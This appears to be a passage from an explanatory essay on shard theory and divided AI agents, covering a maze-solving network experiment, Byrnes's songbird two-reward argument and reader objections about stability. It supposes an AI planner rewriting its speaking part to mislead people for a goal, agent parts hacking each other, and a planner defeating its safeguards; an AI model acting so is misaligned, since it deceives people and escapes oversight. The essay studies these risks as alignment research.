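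On this view, reward trained the agent's values, but the agent does not necessarily pursue reward. A child's juice shard steers the child towards getting juice, not necessarily towards whatever produces the most reward signal.

The two theories overlap, because a learned value function can also respond differently in different situations. But they suggest different results in at least three kinds of test, none of which has settled the matter:

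- **Trade-offs.** Suppose an agent has accurate predictions and the same needs in two rooms. If it adds its values with fixed weights, it should trade juice for biscuits at the same rate in both. If the sight of a familiar juice bar activates a juice shard, the rate could change even though the available rewards are the same.
- **Removing a reward.** If the agent adds separate predictions, setting a weight to zero changes every choice it evaluates. A shard that past rewards created would keep its influence until further training weakened it.
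- **Self-modification.** A summed valuation gives the same answer wherever somebody offers an edit. With shards, the answer could depend on which ones the offer activates, just as the robot's drives entrenched themselves when they were in control.

Turner and others ran a related experiment in 2023 on a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by altering them. This shows that one reward can produce several goals that depend on context, but not that any bargaining occurs between the goals or that brains work this way.

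### A bird that needs two rewards

Byrnes has also argued that some parts of one agent should have different rewards. He was responding to Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward is enough, and his main example is a young songbird. The part of its brain that controls singing should receive more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides how to spend the day should find practice more rewarding when the song sounds worse, because a poor singer needs more practice. A bad singer would have little incentive to practise if it had only the first signal, and would learn to sing badly if it had only the second.

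Byrnes says evolution solved the problem by giving the two areas different signals. The dopamine recordings in songbirds support the claim about singing, since they show errors in the bird's performance, but they don't test the signal for practice.

A reader suggested that a bird with one reward and enough time could discover the long-term benefit of practice, but later withdrew most of this argument. Byrnes agreed that a perfect reward signal might be enough in principle but doubted that anyone could design one.

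Byrnes gives a further reason to keep some parts away from the main reward. If a camper sees a huge spider and his brain changes everything that contributed to the unpleasant experience, he might learn to avoid spiders, but he might also learn not to notice them. Perception therefore needs to be trained for accuracy, even when the truth is unwelcome. Similarly, if an AI is trying to invent a better solar panel, Byrnes would separately train the part that talks to people to be clear and honest. Otherwise the AI might choose its words to manipulate people into helping with the panel.

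### Whether a divided agent would leave itself alone

Byrnes argues that an agent with such different parts need not rewrite itself to give them all the same goal. He compares it to a person who cares about world peace and human flourishing and owns a program that plays to win at chess. The owner doesn't want to give the program those goals, because it is more useful as it is. Byrnes would also leave his own visual system alone, because he wants to see what is there.

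The comparison fits the earlier account of realistic agents. The chess program can't modify its owner, but suppose the yard robot's planner can retrain the robot's vision to report water wherever it looks. The planner predicts that the robot would then walk to dry ground and drink less, so it leaves the vision unchanged. The planner alone makes this decision, and it keeps the vision accurate because that helps it get water.

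The solar-panel AI is a harder case, because its planner might build a better panel if the part that speaks were willing to mislead people, which gives it a reason to change that part. Byrnes therefore claims only that a divided agent can be stable, not that it always will be. He adds that if one part were an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeker, it would need to share his own goals. He also warns that parts might trick or hack each other. The danger is greatest when the planner can defeat its safeguards but its motives are not yet reliable, and he wants designers to make that period as short as possible.

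Another reader objected that evolution can safely use competing drives but human designers can't. Evolution could test millions of birds in a fairly stable environment and adjust the strength of each drive until the balance worked. An AI's environment may change quickly, its parts may improve at different rates, and it may be able to modify itself, any of which could upset the balance. Even people, who live in conditions somewhat different from those that shaped their brains, sometimes freeze their credit cards in ice to keep themselves from spending money later.

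Byrnes conceded that this might be right. He replied that designers can't avoid the problem by choosing a unified agent, because training updates and human feedback also change an AI and aren't guided by its current goals. He added that an AI in a complicated world will have incomplete ideas about what it wants, and that these can conflict. He proposed testing, transparency and other layers of protection, but offered no way to keep the parts in balance once they can edit each other.
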